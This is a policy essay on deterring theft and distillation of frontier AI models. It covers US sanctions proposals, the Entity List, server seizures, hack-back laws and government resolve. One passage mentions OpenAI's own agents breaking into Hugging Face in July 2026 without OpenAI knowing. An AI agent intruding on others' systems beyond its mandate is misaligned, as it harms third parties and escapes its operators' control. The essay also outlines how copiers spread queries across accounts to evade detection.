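Gekker and colleagues also admit that naming a target advertises it. A government that declares model weights a strategic asset confirms that they are worth stealing, and may suggest that it doubts how well the laboratories guard them. Foreign intelligence services would learn little from this, since they already pursue American AI, but a criminal gang might learn more. Suppose an attempted theft would cost a gang $150,000 and have a 10% chance of success. The gang would not try if it expected to sell the model for $1 million. If the declaration convinced it that buyers would pay $5 million, it would expect a profit of $350,000. If it saw only a 2% chance of being caught,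 deterring it would then require a punishment as bad as losing $17.5 million. However, newspapers already report what the leading models cost to train, so the gang might not learn much from a declaration.

### What carries over to non-state attackers

The proposed strategy is for deterring states, and the consequences it mentions, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, are aimed at governments. The internal plan could still help against any attacker, because officials will act faster if they have agreed in advance who investigates, who may seize a server and who contacts the laboratory. Gekker and colleagues also want the plan to define what companies must do. A duty to report break-ins would be especially useful against criminals, given that OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the hacker who got into its messaging system in 2023.

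The public statement carries over less well, because each response depends on what the attacker has and on what the defender knows.

| Response | What the attacker must have | What the defender must know |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | A government that values good relations | Which government was responsible |
| Export restrictions | A business that needs American goods | The company's name, and those of its affiliates |
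| Asset freeze | Money or property within reach of American law | Who owns it |
| Criminal charges that lead to a trial | A reason to live in or visit a country that would make the arrest | The name of a person |
| Seizure of servers or web addresses | Equipment in a cooperative country | Which equipment the attacker uses |
| Covert attack on the attacker's network | Equipment anywhere | Which equipment the attacker uses, and who else depends on it |

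A government must identify a company to forbid exports to it, but it can seize a server without knowing who rented it. The most credible public threat against gangs that stay anonymous is therefore to keep finding and seizing their equipment. The government could also warn any country that knowingly shelters them, but this helps only if that country can control them.

### Sanctions on companies that copy models

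The United States has gone furthest towards punishing distillation. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memorandum about it. He accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memorandum, he promised that the government would share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from an AI think tank, objects that Kratsios's memorandum did not specify penalties or address the copiers' access to American chips.

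The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* by 43 votes to 0. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and the middlemen who supply them with fraudulent accounts. The department would publish their names, and a panel of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The president could also freeze their property. CBO's official cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), put the required spending at $35 million up to 2031.

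Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation. It seems not to have become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A milder bipartisan proposal from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on resisting distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

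Meanwhile, the government had begun to name companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies matched each company with the models it had allegedly copied. They also described copying as central to how these companies build AI. They wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

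Distillation is easier to trace than most theft because every question passes through the victim's servers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes how copiers respond by spreading their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. A laboratory that sees only its own share of the requests may not recognise the pattern, so comparing records with competitors helps. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that laboratories have shared little, partly because their lawyers worry about competition law, and calls on the government to confirm that narrow exchanges are legal.

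### Why a sanction needs a name

In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others to the Entity List because of a risk that they would divert advanced AI chips to unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), anyone who wants to send them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The entries give the companies' names and countries, and an alias that two of them use. Suppliers can check customers against these details, but doing so wouldn't identify a gang that rents computers under a stolen identity.

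A large company also can't easily abandon its name. Alibaba has customers, employees, contracts and shares that trade in New York, and would lose most of them if it took a new identity. If distillation saves a company $200 million a year and being put on the list would cost it $1 billion a year, a 20% chance of being listed is enough to cancel the benefit. A gang, however, can quickly change its name, as Evil Corp did repeatedly after the United States sanctioned it. The middlemen who resell access to American models are somewhere in between, because they need customers to find them but have much less to lose than Alibaba.

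Even a named company has reason to stop only if it can avoid the penalty by stopping. Suppose existing controls on chip exports to China already cost the company in the example $900 million of that $1 billion. Listing would then cost it only another $100 million, so it would go on copying even if it were certain to be listed. The same problem arises if it expects the United States to list it eventually for some other reason. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

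Just Security defends leaving such decisions to the president, because if sanctions were automatic, the United States would have nothing to offer a company that agreed to stop. The argument is sound, since a threat deters only if those who comply expect to be spared. But companies that see the government postpone sanctions may conclude that it will never impose them. In April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3. Some of the copying may have happened before the warning, but nothing suggests that the warning changed Moonshot's behaviour.

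Sanctions would also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might have to check whether they could keep using them. Just Security argues that these harms justify careful exemptions, not inaction. The harms also give a Chinese company another reason to doubt that the sanctions will come.

The proposed public list could also include innocent companies. In the Taiwanese press article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) reports criticism that the bill defines an attack largely by whether someone broke a company's terms of service, a private contract that the company can change. Critics also fear that the list would rest on AI companies' own accusations. They want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying, and they want the government to publish a summary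 of the evidence against each listed company. These changes would reduce wrongful blame, making the threat of being listed fairer and probably stronger.

The three agencies also recommended that when an AI company suspects an account of distilling its model, it subtly alter the answers without telling the user. The company doesn't need to know who is behind the account. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never find out. The measure would be useless as a punishment if it stayed secret, because nobody can fear a penalty they don't know about. It works better as denial, because it spoils the data the copier is collecting. Now that the agencies have published the advice, anyone who distils an American model has to wonder which of its answers are sound.

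### Disrupting attackers without knowing who they are

Investigators can usually identify an attacker's machines more confidently than the people behind them, so they can seize the machines before they know whom to punish. Seizures have so far tended to reduce attacks for only weeks or months, so supporters of disruption want governments to repeat the seizures.

Suppose a gang earns the same amount every day and needs 30 days to rebuild after the police seize its servers. One seizure a year would cost it 8% of its income, and six would cost it 49%. If AI agents could rebuild the servers in two days, six seizures would cost it only 3%. To cause the same loss as before, the police would have to seize the servers 15 times as often.

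Taking a gang's money avoids this problem, since software can't rebuild its savings. But this requires finding the gang's cryptocurrency and getting control of it, and it has no effect on someone who steals a model for their own use. Seizing servers might recover a stolen model, but only if the police got every copy. If a thief has hidden three copies and the police have an independent 50% chance of finding each, they have a 12.5% chance of finding all three.

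In 2018 the US military's Cyber Command adopted a policy called persistent engagement, under which government hackers work continuously against adversaries' networks instead of waiting for an attack. The scholars who developed the idea think that states have tacitly agreed to compete in this way short of armed conflict. Siebens and Pytlak describe persistent engagement as the prevailing view among defence specialists but doubt that it deters anyone, partly because it doesn't make clear which acts a government wants to stop. A gang also has no reason to hold back if the operations continue however it behaves, although they may reduce the number of attacks it can carry out.

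Continuous operations inside another state's networks also risk alarming that state. The access that lets a government watch hackers also lets it damage the networks, and the other state can't tell which it intends. Americans were alarmed to find Chinese hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, inside American infrastructure, and China could react the same way to American operations.

Several governments have moved towards punishing or disrupting hackers. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that allows its police and armed forces to disable servers used in serious attacks, and Britain announced a new cyber command the same month. Sean Cairncross, the American national cyber director, told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that the United States had to increase "the cost and risk" for malicious hackers. Congress's draft defence bill for 2026 directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for deterring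 cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure the military relies on. About 70 countries and organisations belong to the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, through which they can plan joint operations against gangs. A gang that attacked an AI laboratory could become a target of these measures, though none of them is specifically about laboratories.

### Letting companies strike back

American law generally forbids companies from breaking into someone else's computer, even to delete their own stolen files. A company can close accounts, sue, or ask a court for control of the web addresses that hackers use, as Microsoft has often done. Some politicians want to let companies do more. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a 2019 bill that Congress never passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or destroy stolen files.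 In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to attack a nation's enemies, for use against foreign cybercriminals. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but did not clearly endorse private break-ins.

Speed is the best argument for letting AI laboratories act against their attackers. A laboratory may see an attack hours or days before the police do, and it has skilled staff and models that can break into well-defended networks. The United States seized QTFY's web addresses more than eight years after the group's first listed attack. A laboratory that acted in the first hour might delete the only stolen copy of its weights before the thief could make another.

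But the laboratory also knows least about who attacked it in that first hour. If Hugging Face had been free to strike back in July 2026, it might have attacked OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. In other break-ins, the attacking machine may belong to another victim.

A company may also be too willing to risk a mistake, because much of the harm would fall on other people. A government might wait until it was 75% sure of the culprit, while a company that gave little weight to bystanders or diplomacy might strike at 40%.

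Siebens and Pytlak think governments should not encourage companies to act against foreigners without official approval. A licence could require that approval for each operation and make the company pay for its mistakes. But under international law, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If American officials approved an operation that shut down a hospital abroad, the hospital's government could blame the United States. Closer supervision also makes private retaliation more like a government operation, so it adds less to what government hackers could do.

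### Whether a government would act for a private company

Siebens and Pytlak argue that deterring cyberattacks depends mainly on political resolve, not technology. If, for example, a government has a 60% chance of identifying whoever attacks a laboratory and a 10% chance of then doing anything serious, the attacker faces a 6% chance of punishment. Better investigators who raised the chance of identification to 90% would increase this only to 9%, while a government that acted half the time would increase it to 30% without any improvement in identification.

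Governments hesitate to punish these attacks partly because they spy on one another. A state that imposed severe penalties for stealing secrets would invite the same treatment when its own spies were caught. States also haven't agreed on how much damage a cyberattack must do before it counts as an armed attack, so neither side can be sure what the other would consider going too far. Striking a gang carries some of this risk too, because its servers are in some state's territory.

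Economic punishment can also escalate. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need. Both governments suspended their measures in November. A president deciding whether to punish the theft of one company's model would have to consider the effect on carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as on the laboratory.

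Governments have nevertheless acted on behalf of private companies. The United States charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking American businesses, and it imposed new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015 after the attack on Sony Pictures. Later that year, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese commercial hacking. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal business secrets to benefit its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. The fall had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can't have caused all of it, though the criminal charges might have contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

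This is probably the closest precedent for a national AI deterrence strategy, and it suggests that a specific, believable threat can partly restrain a state for a year or two. The agreement also depended on one person being able to make a promise on behalf of the hackers. The United States could not have made a similar agreement with a loose collection of criminals, even if it had known all their names.
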